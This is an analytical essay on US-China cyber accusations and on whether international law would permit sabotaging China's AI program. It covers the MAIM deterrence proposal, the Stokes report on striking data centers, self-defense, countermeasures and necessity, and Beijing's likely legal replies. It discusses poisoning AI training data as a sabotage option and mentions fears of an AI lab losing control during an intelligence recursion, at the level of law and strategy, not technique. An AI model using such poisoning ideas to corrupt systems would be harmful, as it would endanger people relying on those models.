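China's sabotage charge over the time center closely resembles one Washington had been making against Beijing. In May 2023 Microsoft and American agencies described a Chinese state hacking group called Volt Typhoon. In February 2024 the agencies said the group had entered communications, energy, transport and water systems, some of them at least five years earlier, so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. They reasoned partly from the choice of targets, because a water utility has few secrets worth stealing. Like China's charge, this is an inference about intent, but it is stronger because it draws on many similar targets rather than one timing center.

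Beijing first denied any role in Volt Typhoon. In 2024 CVERC published three reports that called it an American invention and tried to connect the evidence to ransomware criminals. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that, at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, which the Americans present took as an indirect admission. China has not publicly admitted responsibility.

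By 2026 Beijing was answering new accusations with its own. On 26 August the Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had seized the internet domains of two hacking platforms. Chinese hackers had used the platforms against the Justice Department, NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate, according to CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026). The department said that a firm in China ran the platforms and that its clients included the PLA and China's civilian intelligence agency.

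The next day a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said the American statement lacked evidence and brought up the time center. He accused the NSA of "pre-positioning" the ability to disrupt Chinese infrastructure, the term American officials use for Volt Typhoon's activity. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) also reports his complaint that Washington had never responded about the time center. The NSA had responded, but only by refusing to confirm or deny the allegation.

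China's accusations of American hacking make it easier for governments that want to stay out of the dispute to treat it as a quarrel between two spying powers. They don't disprove the American charge against China, since both countries may well be hacking.

A further accusation came on 4 December. Hackers tied to China are suspected of using an AI-powered tool called Artex to breach several American agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately comment. The activity described so far is espionage, and officials have not alleged sabotage.

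### Chinese AI companies as victims

No Chinese accusation made public by early December 2026 appears to name an AI company or a data center as the victim of an American government operation. The closest case involving a named company dates from January 2025, when DeepSeek, whose models had just become famous, restricted new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. The Chinese security firm QiAnXin told state media that password-guessing attempts against DeepSeek came from American internet addresses. Such addresses don't identify the attackers, because criminals all over the world rent or hijack machines in the United States.

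In July 2025 QiAnXin said that a group it calls NightEagle had spied on Chinese organizations in defense, chips, quantum technology and AI since at least 2023. It chose the name because the hackers worked during the Chinese night, which is daytime in North America. In August 2026 an unnamed expert told Feng that NightEagle had stolen emails from one victim for nearly a year. The expert also said the group began sustained attacks on sectors using large AI models after China's model industry took off, and was especially interested in AI for aerospace. Feng's report names no company among the victims.

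According to *Hacking group ‘NightEagle’ targeting China’s high-tech sector expands operations to Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026), other researchers have not confirmed the North American link. Kaspersky has since found the group inside Russian companies, so at least one firm outside China has seen it. An American agency would have reasons to spy on both countries, but so would others. Even if the NSA is responsible, the claim concerns stolen information, not a damaged model or a stopped training run.

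In September 2026, American agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and three other Chinese AI companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a rival's model. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says the firms broke American companies' terms of use, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Breaking terms of use is much less serious than an armed attack, or even than the unauthorized entry that China's sovereignty rule forbids.

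The same month, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, had changed what hackers could do to China's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Chen also said nothing about China's own offensive use of AI.

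## The Western legal case for disabling China's AI program

No American attack on a Chinese AI project is publicly known, but American writers have discussed the idea openly since 2025. Their proposals are mostly about strategy and contain little legal argument. A lawyer defending such an attack would have to combine the proposals' account of the danger with rules from separate writing on self-defense and cyber operations, and those rules are hard to apply to that danger.

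### The proposals

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that no great power would let a rival build it alone. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run, the long computation that produces a model, to missile strikes on data centers.

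MAIM is partly a forecast and partly advice. The TIME op-ed *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* gives the advice most bluntly, urging Washington to make clear that a destabilizing rival project "will provoke retaliation" and to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The idea of bombing data centers predates MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the AI safety institute MIRI, notes that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a moratorium on frontier AI in 2023 whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted an international agreement first, although a treaty cannot bind a country that refuses to join it.

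Critics at RAND, an American research organization, called threats to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that such threats are self-defense, because the state that bids for total dominance is the coercer. In their view such a bid "can be considered an act of war". Their clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They also want MAIM to include agreed escalation ladders, inspections and talks.

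The op-ed had promised retaliation, but in their reply Hendrycks and Khoja explain that MAIM does not depend on it, because states would disrupt a project when they saw it as an imminent threat rather than waiting to be attacked. This description of MAIM is more accurate but harder to defend legally, because international law allows force mainly in response to an attack.

Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, took a different approach in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He assumes for the sake of argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, is near or already exists. One of his nine recommendations is an exercise in which officials would work through when and how the United States might intervene against China's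 AGI effort. He also recommends opening diplomatic channels with Beijing and preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first.

The options Stokes discusses include military strikes on data centers, even before China has AGI. But he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French account of the report. Most of this is missing from the headlines. The title of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presents an exercise as a demand. The title of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, is closer to what Stokes wrote.

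At an online event in early September 2026, he said that the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, answered that striking data centers over how China might use them in the future would be "the height of recklessness".

Neither MAIM nor Stokes's exercise is known to be American policy. The American and Chinese governments have announced talks. CNAS notes that President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussions.

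### Self-defense

The United States and many other governments hold that a state may use force against an imminent armed attack as well as one that has begun. The classic test of imminence comes from a dispute over an 1837 raid, in which British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. U.S. Secretary of State Daniel Webster later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

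Hendrycks and Khoja supply most of the premises for an argument that would stretch this test to cover AI. A country that alone had superintelligence might be able to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons and then dictate terms to them, and its rivals could not rely on its promises. Once AI systems took over AI research, one country might gain a decisive lead within months, and a state that waited to be attacked might be unable to respond. On this reasoning, a state's last chance to defend itself comes before any attack, as Israel argued about Iran. A lawyer could add that in 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to rule out even the use of nuclear weapons "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake.

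That opinion supports the case less than it seems to, because the Court was considering what a state may do once it has a right of self-defense and did not hold that a threat to survival creates that right. Ten years earlier, in Nicaragua v. United States, the Court had found that international law limits a sovereign state's armaments only where the state has accepted the limits. If building missiles doesn't count as an attack by China, it's hard to see how training an AI model could.

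Two American lawyers who are otherwise fairly open to sabotage, former US Cyber Command legal adviser Gary Corn and law professor Eric Talbot Jensen, reach the same conclusion. They examined operations against China's AI data in a book chapter, which they summarized in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to be an imminent armed attack or a use of force, which rules out self-defense as a response. They reached this view before AI did much AI research. Faster progress since then strengthens the claim that a rival's AI could become dangerous, but it is not evidence that Beijing has decided to attack.

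The factual premise is also in doubt. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out that nuclear weapons are fairly simple machines, that hackers cannot reach them directly because they are not networked, and that many are on submarines whose noise is hard to detect at sea. Governments that felt threatened could also protect their arsenals further, though some methods, such as automatic launch systems, would be extremely dangerous. Goldstein and Salib argue that if deterrence holds, a United States that lost the race could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubts that even superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence. Stokes himself writes that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance.

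In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether either country could get far enough ahead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. They may be right, but a government would have to prove this about a particular Chinese project and also show that China meant to use the result in an attack.

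The UN Charter also makes deterrence difficult, because it forbids threats of force as well as force itself. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that if using force in a given case would be unlawful, threatening to use it would be too. If the United States warned that it would bomb a Chinese data center once training reached a certain point, the warning would therefore probably violate the Charter even if no attack followed. Threatening sabotage that falls short of force would not break that rule.

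Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt as officials grasp the danger, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. The comparison is weaker for law than for strategy. Nuclear deterrence relies on a promise to strike back after an attack, and states already had a right to respond to attacks. MAIM would require a new right to strike first. Grimal and Pollard (2023) argue that AI advice could make some force against non-imminent threats lawful, but even they call that a "highly provocative stance". Few international lawyers would currently accept the self-defense premise.

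### Sabotage that is not force

The legal case is stronger for operations that do not amount to force, because they do not require a right of self-defense. In *"Attacking" Big Data*, Corn and Jensen (2023) note that AI systems depend on large, accurate data sets and that China's mass collection of data gives it an advantage. They ask whether the United States could lawfully undermine that advantage. Their main example is data poisoning, or corrupting the data a model learns from, but they also consider operations that deny access to data.

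They think data poisoning is unlikely to be a use of force. Most lawyers would agree, because corrupted data by itself injures nobody. Stuxnet, by contrast, was malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Corn and Jensen note that many writers call Stuxnet a use of force, although no state has made that claim.

However, a company might use a corrupted model in a hospital or traffic system, where its errors could kill people. An attacker who foresaw this would have trouble arguing that the operation was harmless, even if the deaths came a year later.

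Their next claim is more contested. They hold that no rule makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, just as none forbids espionage, and they point out that states have long practised sabotage in peacetime. They cite German agents' destruction of munitions at Black Tom, in New York harbor, in 1916, when the United States was neutral, and software that the United States is said to have doctored in the 1980s, causing an explosion on a Soviet pipeline.

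Neither example shows that sabotage is lawful. In 1939 a claims commission held Germany responsible for Black Tom, and Germany later paid. The pipeline story depends largely on one former official's memoir, and some historians doubt it. In a closer case, French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in a New Zealand port in 1985. France had to apologize and pay seven million dollars for a breach of international law.

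Secret practice is poor evidence of a legal right in any case, because states that commit sabotage nearly always deny it. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, recalls the Court's reasoning in the Nicaragua case that a state weakens a rule by claiming its conduct is lawful, not by breaking the rule and denying it.

### Intervention and sovereignty

The main restraint on actions short of force is the rule of non-intervention. An action breaks this rule if it is coercive and targets matters a state is entitled to decide for itself, which lawyers call its *domaine réservé*. In 1986 the Court gave as examples a state's political, economic, social and cultural system and its foreign policy. No treaty restricts China's development of AI, so its decision to pursue AI is almost certainly one of these matters.

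The argument therefore depends on whether the operation is coercive. Corn and Jensen reason that corrupting data is not coercive in itself. Whether the data are public or private may affect whether the operation touches a reserved matter, but it does not settle whether the operation is coercive. In their view, that depends on the outcome the attacker intends. The operation could be an unlawful intervention if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative, but it might not be if it merely made a Chinese model worse. They would judge each case separately, considering among other things where the data came from and how important they were to AI development at the time, and they admit that there is very little state practice to guide them.

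This allows some data sabotage that breaks no rule they recognize. Corn and Jensen refer to "carefully crafted precision tools" that might not cross any threshold in international law. They say they are not advocating such operations, only finding that the law does not exclude them.

MAIM is hard to defend as non-coercive. A deterrent works only if the other side knows about it and changes its plans, so Washington would have to tell Beijing which kinds of AI research it would sabotage. That looks like an attempt to dictate China's decisions. A secret operation that only slowed a Chinese laboratory would be easier to defend, but it wouldn't deter Beijing. Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal for escalating interventions makes the problem worse, because each step is meant to communicate rising discomfort.

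An attacker can reply that coercion must leave the victim no real choice, and that China could always continue its AI program. Governments have never agreed on how much pressure counts as coercion. The objection that sabotage is coercive remains strong when the sabotage is meant to end a national program.

Sovereignty is the other obstacle. Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law, divides governments into three groups:

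- France and the African Union, which has 55 member states, treat any unauthorized access to another state's networks as a violation. China's stated position is similar.
- Most Western governments and Japan accept sovereignty as a rule but look for physical damage, lost functionality or interference with government functions.
- Britain rejects such a rule, and the United States has avoided committing itself.

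Under the first group's view, data poisoning is unlawful as soon as the intruder gets into a Chinese network. The second group's view is harder to apply, because the corrupted system may appear to work normally for months. A state could argue that the system lost functionality when the data changed, but this would be hard to prove until something went wrong. Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving toward the first view. The African Union adds many states to that side, but he acknowledges that a majority does not make custom, and most of the states with large cyber forces still hold one of the other views.

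Kurosaki wrote to show how exposed American AI is, but his argument also applies to Chinese AI. Washington now treats model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, as a national security asset, and a June 2026 executive order directed agencies to prioritize the cyber defense of AI systems. To call the theft or corruption of American AI unlawful, the United States would probably have to adopt a stricter rule on sovereignty, which would also make most American sabotage of Chinese AI unlawful. If it keeps the permissive view, it preserves the legal case for disabling China's program but gives up much of the legal protection for its own.

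### Countermeasures

If sabotage would break the rules on sovereignty or intervention, one possible legal justification is that it is a countermeasure. A countermeasure must stay short of force and respond to an earlier breach of international law, in this case by China. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, its purpose must be to make the wrongdoer stop or repair the breach. It must also be proportionate, be reversible as far as possible, and end when the wrongdoer complies. The injured state should normally give notice first, though several Western governments say this requirement does not always apply to cyber operations.

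Countermeasures would therefore be lawful only if China had broken a rule, and developing AI does not break one. Corn and Jensen asked whether Chinese AI research could be a prohibited intervention, which might have allowed countermeasures, and concluded that it usually is not. American complaints about distillation mainly concern companies breaking other companies' terms of use. Stokes argues that China's alleged theft of American intellectual property would justify stealing China's AGI technology. This argument has some moral appeal, but past thefts do not justify stealing indefinitely, and on the common view that espionage is not unlawful, the theft would not need this justification.

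The strongest Chinese breach to cite is probably Volt Typhoon, the Chinese intrusions into American power, water and transport systems. Washington cannot comfortably say they violated the rule of sovereignty while it avoids recognizing that rule. It could call them intervention instead, because Chinese officials reportedly linked them to American support for Taiwan. That link would make the intrusions pressure on American foreign policy, and the Court gives foreign policy as an example of a reserved matter.

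Even then, the United States could perhaps shut down a Chinese computing site only for a while, with a promise to restore it once the malware was gone. It could not end China's AI program in response to Volt Typhoon, because the program is not the breach and would have to be allowed to continue when the breach stopped. Corrupting training data also fits the test of reversibility poorly, since Kurosaki notes that such damage is often hard to detect or undo. Nearly all lawyers accept the doctrine of countermeasures, but probably few would stretch it this far.

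### Necessity

A state could plead necessity even if China had done nothing wrong. Under Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community as a whole, and the state making the plea must not have contributed to the situation.

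Necessity covers one of the feared dangers better than self-defense does. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state running an intelligence recursion might lose control of the AI it created, which would threaten its allies as well as its rivals. Such an accident is not an armed attack, because nobody decides to attack anyone, but it could be a peril of the kind necessity requires. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled on a Danube dam project with Slovakia that Hungary had abandoned, citing environmental dangers. The Court said that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was already certain and inevitable.

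The Court still ruled against Hungary. It found Hungary's fears too uncertain, thought Hungary had other ways to deal with the danger, and added that Hungary had helped to bring the situation about. An American plea would face all three objections. AI researchers disagree about how likely a loss of control is. The United States also has alternatives, including talks with Beijing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes another, which is to make the AI ecosystem more resilient instead of racing. By Hendrycks and Khoja's own account, most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and the leading ones are American. A government that lets its own companies pursue the dangerous research can hardly claim that it had no part in creating the danger.

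Sabotage might also fail to remove the danger. Attacks on computing hardware would probably delay a large AI program by a few years at most, which makes it harder to argue that they are the only means of protection. A delay could still be worth having if governments used it to agree on controls. Most lawyers accept necessity in exceptional cases, but Kurosaki calls it narrow and contested, and the prevailing view is that it cannot excuse the use of force.

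### Three acts compared

The answer depends heavily on what the attacker does. The table assumes that the United States acts in peacetime, without China's consent or Security Council approval.

| | Corrupting training data | Cutting a data center's power by computer | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of force? | Most lawyers say no, unless physical harm follows | Depends on the damage, how long it lasts and who else loses power | Yes |
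| Unlawful intervention? | Disputed; likelier if the aim is to make China change its policy | Likely if the aim is to stop the program | Yes, since force is coercive |
| Breach of sovereignty? | Yes on the strict view, uncertain on the others | Yes for most governments that accept the rule | Yes |
| Possible excuse | Countermeasure or necessity, both weak | The same, if the act stays below force | Self-defense, which few lawyers would accept |

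Corrupting training data is the easiest option to defend legally, and China would find it hard to respond lawfully with force. Paul Stephan, a law professor interviewed in the University of Virginia's *Big Data and War*, has proposed a norm against armed responses to attacks on data that cause no direct physical injury to people or property. Such a norm would protect an American operation of this kind from a military response, but it would also protect a Chinese operation against American laboratories.

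The power cut is the hardest to classify. If the site loses electricity for an hour and restarts undamaged, few governments would call it a use of force. If the operation wrecks transformers or blacks out a nearby hospital, it begins to resemble bombing. A shutdown that lasts several weeks and costs billions without destroying anything falls between these cases. The Netherlands has said that a cyber operation with very serious financial or economic effects might qualify as force, and France does not rule out force without physical damage. A lawyer advising Washington could not promise that an operation large enough to set back a national program would not count as force. Stokes, as Wilkins quotes him, thinks cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", but this prediction does not settle whether China would have a legal right to retaliate.

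The legality of a missile strike depends almost entirely on whether it is self-defense. Data centers are already targets in war. Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Once two states are at war, the law of armed conflict permits attacks on a data center that makes an effective contribution to military action, if the expected civilian harm is not excessive. But that law does not give any state the right to start a war. The United States would have no self-defense claim for a first strike on a computing site in mainland China, and the strike would almost certainly be an armed attack, which would give China the right to defend itself.

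American allies would have to decide quickly whether to take part. Under the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition, a state commits aggression if it lets another state use its territory for an act of aggression against a third. Japan hosts many of the bases from which the United States might launch such a strike, so before any aircraft took off, its government would need to decide whether training an AI model can count as an armed attack.

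## How Beijing would answer that case

China has not yet had to answer the legal case for disabling its AI program, because no government has admitted attacking it. The closest evidence is the Chinese reaction to Stokes's report in September 2026, but that reaction included little legal argument. What Beijing would argue after a real attack can only be inferred from that reaction, its AI diplomacy and its conduct in earlier disputes.

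### Reactions to the Stokes report

CNAS published the report on 27 August, according to the Taiwanese news article *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (愛傳媒, 2026). Chinese articles about the report appeared on 4 September, when the *South China Morning Post* reported Stokes's remarks at the online event.

Guancha, a nationalist news site in Shanghai, gave the most detailed media reply that morning. Its *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) accused Stokes of treating a technology that does not yet exist as a reason to attack Chinese civilian infrastructure. It added that technological competition does not justify declaring war, and that threatening strikes and espionage seriously violates the basic norms of international relations. It did not name a treaty or a rule. Much of its criticism came from an American, William Hartung, and it acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a government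 decision. China.com's military channel and 华侨网, a Chinese-language outlet in Canada, reprinted the article the same day, but news sites constantly copy each other, so the reprints are not evidence of a coordinated campaign.

In Kankan News' *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), from Shanghai's state broadcaster, the AI researcher Peng Jiahao said Americans were wrong to treat AGI like a nuclear weapon. He thinks AGI will be a base for nearly all future technology, like the internet, which nobody calls a weapon.

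The harshest response came from Hu Xijin, the former editor of Global Times. *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (Hu, 2026) argued that China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war. Hu wanted China to hit American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States, using long-range missiles with conventional warheads. He said he wanted to make people like Stokes afraid to consider such a strike. Hu wrote as a private citizen and explained that officials in neither country discuss such a confrontation in public. He also urged Chinese think tanks to publish their own proposals in reply.

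Neither the Foreign Ministry nor the Chinese embassy in Washington appears to have answered Stokes. The closest official statement came on 14 September, when a reporter asked about American technology leaders who had called for slower AI development. One of them had described China's AI as a security risk. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that spreading "threat narratives" served nobody's interest and disrupted global AI governance. The PLA's news website carried Xinhua's report of his answer, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026). It is unclear whether PLA writers have answered Stokes in their own journals.

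The ministry was willing to talk about AI in general. On 24 August its spokesman Lin Jian had accused American officials of "technology bullying and unilateral coercion" over social media posts about Chinese companies, according to China.com's *外交部驳斥美官员攻击中国科技企业 坚决反对科技霸凌* (2026). 直新闻's *美国要打造封闭AI产业链 扼杀中国AI产业发展* (2026) reported that the ministry also took a question on 10 September about American plans for an AI platform in Panama. It most likely stayed silent on Stokes because he held no office. 愛傳媒 reported that the two governments were preparing AI safety talks for the middle of the month, ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi, so Beijing also had a reason not to give the report more attention.

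Guancha's two main points would both be useful to a Chinese lawyer. The more useful one is that the threat does not yet exist, which is a short version of the argument that no armed attack is imminent. This is the central weakness of the American case. The other point, that the data centers are civilian, matters less at this stage because the UN Charter forbids a first strike on a military site too. Their civilian status becomes legally important only once two countries are at war, although it may impress the public at any time.

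### Chinese scholars on AGI and deterrence

A detailed Chinese rebuttal of MAIM is hard to find. Zhao Minghao, a professor at Fudan University, has urged governments to replace "Mutually Assured Destruction" with "Mutually Assured Survival", according to a summary of China-US Focus' *The AI Arms Race, the “TikTok Model,” and Mutually Assured Survival*. Zhao seems to be answering the older nuclear doctrine, although the phrase sounds like a reply to MAIM.

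Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) in June. In it, Lu Chuanying notes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, and describes a Chinese approach that puts applications ahead of ever stronger models. If he is right, China is not making a bid for AI dominance that other countries could deter.

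Some foreign observers agree. The introduction to *PLA Daily translation: reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, on the forum LessWrong, describes this as the prevailing expert view. It cites the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which sets adoption targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 but none for frontier research.

An American official could answer that a plan to spread AI widely does not rule out a race for the frontier. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that several leading Chinese scientists expect AGI to emerge from AI that acts in the physical world, and that China has begun testing the idea across a whole city. DeepSeek's founder has said the company's goal is AGI, and Lu himself calls AGI a "strategic asset".

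Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, comes closest to stating the fear behind MAIM. He writes that AI may help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, so that removing a rival's ability to strike back becomes "both a possibility and a temptation". Since a Chinese scholar shares Hendrycks's premise, Beijing could hardly dismiss it as an American fantasy. But Qi calls for pledges against the first use of nuclear weapons and better management of risk, and does not propose sabotage.

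### AI diplomacy as a legal argument

China has also been building a case that every country has a right to develop AI. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it said all countries should have equal rights to develop and use the technology, and it opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote and with American support, a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. According to CISS, China has since launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. China's Commerce Ministry has also accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" for considering sanctions on Chinese AI companies.

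None of these texts makes it unlawful to sabotage a data center. The resolution isn't binding and applies only to civilian AI, so Washington could say that supporting it conceded nothing about a military project. The texts' main value is political, because a government that has repeatedly endorsed a right to develop AI will find it slightly awkward to defend an attack on someone exercising that right.

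An older rule on cyberspace would help China more. In 2015 a UN expert group that included both countries agreed that states should not, contrary to their legal obligations, use cyber operations to damage critical infrastructure. The rule is voluntary, and the reference to existing obligations makes it partly circular. However, later UN guidance lets each state decide which of its infrastructure is critical, so Beijing could designate its largest AI data centers as critical before anyone attacked them.

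China's opponents can also quote its safety diplomacy. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned in a briefing to the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short term and the long term. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites the warning as a hopeful sign. An American lawyer pleading necessity would cite it as evidence that the danger is real and that Chinese experts know it.

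### A halted training run

Suppose malware shuts down the cooling system of a large data center in Inner Mongolia and stops a training run. The site is idle for three weeks, but nobody is hurt and the equipment survives. After leaks in the American press, Washington admits to the operation and calls it a lawful response to a dangerous project. Every Chinese move in this hypothetical case is an inference.

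Beijing would probably have prepared some of its case in advance, as Wang Xia had advised PLA planners in 2004. Besides listing its data centers as critical infrastructure, it could have repeated its 2021 position that unauthorized entry into a network violates sovereignty, and warned that it would hold any attacker responsible. The warnings would probably have stayed vague, because a precise red line invites an opponent to operate just below it, and a government that does not respond when someone crosses it loses credibility.

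In the first hours Beijing might not know what had happened, because training runs fail for many ordinary reasons. In the Tsinghua collection, Xiao Qian warns that governments may find it increasingly hard to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. If Washington stayed silent, Beijing might too, because announcing the attack would reveal that the site was vulnerable and perhaps what it was training. The Ministry of State Security did not accuse the NSA of hacking the time center until long after the intrusion.

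In its earlier accusations, China struggled to prove who was responsible. The American admission would supply that proof, and the Foreign Ministry could condemn the operation the same day as a violation of Chinese sovereignty and the UN Charter.

CNCERT, the computer emergency team that analysed the intrusion at the time center, would probably follow with an evidence file. Since responsibility would already be settled, the file could concentrate on the damage. Hospitals, banks or universities that had lost computing services would be far more persuasive victims than an AI company whose experiment was interrupted. The file could also quote Americans on their intentions. Wilkins reports a passage in which Stokes considers how a "laggard state" might sabotage a rival's AGI through a cyberattack or by sending in people. Corn and Jensen list possible American interference with North Korean missiles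 among their examples of peacetime sabotage.

The most delicate choice would be whether to call the operation an armed attack. Doing so would give China a claim to self-defense, but the label would be a stretch after three weeks without casualties or lasting damage. It would also go against years of Chinese requests for prudence in applying the law of self-defense to cyberspace, and it would put pressure on Xi Jinping to respond with force. Calling the operation a "cyberattack" and "sabotage" while reserving the right to respond would leave him more freedom.

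China would then ask for an emergency meeting of the Security Council. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain on some resolutions about peaceful settlement, but the Council has rarely enforced this, and China is a party too. The United States would therefore almost certainly veto a resolution, but the vote would still show how much support China had. Russia's mild ceasefire draft on Iran won little support, so Beijing would do better to let a country such as Brazil or Indonesia lead on the draft.

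No country has a veto in the General Assembly, which deplored the American invasion of Grenada in 1983 by 108 votes to 9 and the invasion of Panama in 1989 by 75 votes to 20. Neither resolution reversed the invasion it deplored. Support for China would probably be weaker than in the Grenada vote, since many governments would hesitate to condemn an operation that destroyed nothing visible.

The Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which would not require either country to accept the Court's general jurisdiction over disputes between states, as neither does. The Chagos opinion took about twenty months, so an answer would come too late to affect the crisis, and it would not bind anyone. Beijing also has a strong reason not to ask, because it told the Court in the Chagos case that advisory opinions should not settle purely bilateral disputes. If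 it used one against Washington, it would find it harder to object when Manila tried the same route over the South China Sea, as Bao expects. The Court might also adopt China's strict rule on sovereignty, which would condemn much of China's own hacking.

In the following months Beijing would probably rely more on its domestic law, because there it does not need anyone else's vote:

- **Prosecutions.** Police could name the American operators and offer rewards, as they did in Harbin. Trials would be unlikely unless one of the accused travelled to China or to a country willing to hand them over.
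- **Sanctions.** The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets ministries freeze assets, refuse visas and forbid transactions. It covers foreigners who help endanger China's sovereignty, security or development interests. The Commerce Ministry also keeps an "unreliable entity list" of foreign companies that it can bar from trade and investment.
- **Suits against companies.** A bill that reached its second reading in June 2026 would let public prosecutors sue foreign organizations and individuals for harming national or public interests, according to CNA's *China is building more legal tools for foreign-related disputes* (2026). If it passes, prosecutors could pursue an American supplier whose software had carried the malware, without waiting for the data center's owner to sue.
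- **Suits against the United States.** Under its Foreign State Immunity Law, in force since January 2024, China lets its courts hear some claims against foreign governments for injury or property damage caused by acts on Chinese soil.

The immunity law fits the case poorly. The hackers might never have left Maryland, and a lost training run is not obviously damage to property. In a similar case in 2017, an American appeals court refused to let a Maryland man sue Ethiopia for spying on his computer, because the wrong had not occurred entirely in the United States. Chinese judges could interpret their own law more broadly. Courts in both countries have already received claims of this sort. In March 2025 a federal judge ordered China to pay Missouri about $24 billion over the pandemic, and that December Missouri's attorney general disclosed that Wuhan's government and two research bodies had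 sued the state in a Chinese court for about $50 billion.

Companies would feel the pressure most, because Chinese courts and ministries can reach their factories, customers and staff in China. But punishing firms that had nothing to do with the operation would weaken Beijing's claim to be defending the law. A sanction that broke one of China's international obligations would have to meet the conditions for a countermeasure. China would still have a better legal basis for this than America would for the sabotage. A countermeasure must respond to an earlier breach, and on China's reading of sovereignty, an admitted American break-in to a Chinese network would be one.

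### If the attack came by missile

A missile strike on the same site would make China's legal case much simpler. Nobody could plausibly deny that it was a use of force, and almost any government would call it an armed attack. China would report to the Security Council under Article 51 that it was acting in self-defense, and would not need CNCERT to explain what had happened. Prosecutions and suits would hardly matter. More governments would probably condemn the United States in the General Assembly, especially if technicians had died.

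The next legal question would be how China responded. Hu's proposal to treat the strike as a declaration of war adds nothing legally, since a state can act in self-defense without one. His choice of targets could seriously weaken China's case. A base from which the missiles came would probably be a lawful target, but a commercial American data center in Singapore would be one only if it was helping the American military effort. Hitting it would also violate the sovereignty of an uninvolved country. Iran lost support in this way when it fired on Gulf states in 2026.

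Hu's plan to fire long-range missiles at the United States is even more dangerous, because the Americans could not be sure before impact that the warheads were conventional. Even if the target were lawful, that would be a poor reason to take the risk.

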